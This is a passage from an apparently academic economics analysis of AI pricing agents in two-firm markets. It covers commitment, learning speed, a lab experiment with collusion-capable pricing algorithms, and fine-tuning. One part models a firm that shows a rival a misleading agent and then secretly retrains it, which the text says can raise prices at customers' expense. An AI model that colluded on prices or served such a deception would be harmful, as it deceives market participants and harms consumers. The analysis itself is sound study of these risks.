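This result reverses if undercutting a high-priced rival gains more than undercutting a low-priced one. Faster learning by one firm then slows the other, so each firm always wants to learn faster, and there is no equilibrium unless something limits learning speed.

Here a disposition can influence rivals even if they never see it, because their agents respond to the prices it produces. Hiding an agent's code therefore doesn't always remove the gain from commitment. Selection would also preserve the slow learning rate if firms' survival depended on the same discounted profits. But Askenazi-Golan and colleagues find that the equilibrium rate rises in proportion to the owners' impatience, so a market that removed firms after a few bad weeks might favour faster learners than a patient owner would choose.

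People may not choose as these models assume. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played firms. At the start of each series of rounds, some could hand pricing over to a self-learning algorithm capable of collusion, while others received its recommendations and could override them. Participants delegated more when they could override the algorithm. Prices in both groups were lower than when people set prices without it. The experiment records actual choices and does not assume that participants foresee the result, but no market selection removes firms that choose poorly.

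### Which predictions survive fine-tuning

In the two-firm game, the prediction that agents will use 4 still holds when engineers fine-tune them deliberately, provided that owners want profit and act separately, rivals can see the agents, and engineers can build the same objectives that selection would have tried. Engineers may reach 4 sooner than selection would. They do not have to produce exactly the disposition they intend, since an agent that uses 5 against a rival that uses 4 earns only $0.22 less than the best possible. Selection between agents with such similar earnings is weak, so an economist should expect a range of dispositions around 4.

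Predictions about the direction of change can also hold. If demand grows so that the price becomes 50 − *Q*, the best visible disposition falls from 4 to 2 under both design and selection. The prediction that two firms will drive the price down to cost is less secure, because owners who see their profits disappearing can retrain their agents before either firm closes.

Fine-tuning can also weaken the commitment. Suppose a firm shows its rival an agent that uses a unit cost of $4, waits for the rival to commit to making 12 units, and then secretly retrains the agent to use the true cost of $10. The firm earns $81 instead of $72. A rival that expects this will ignore what the firm shows it, and both firms will go back to using the true cost. In the quantity game, this raises the price from $16 to $20, which benefits the firms at their customers' expense. In the price game, where commitment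 made the agents milder, losing it lowers the price from $18 to $17.33.
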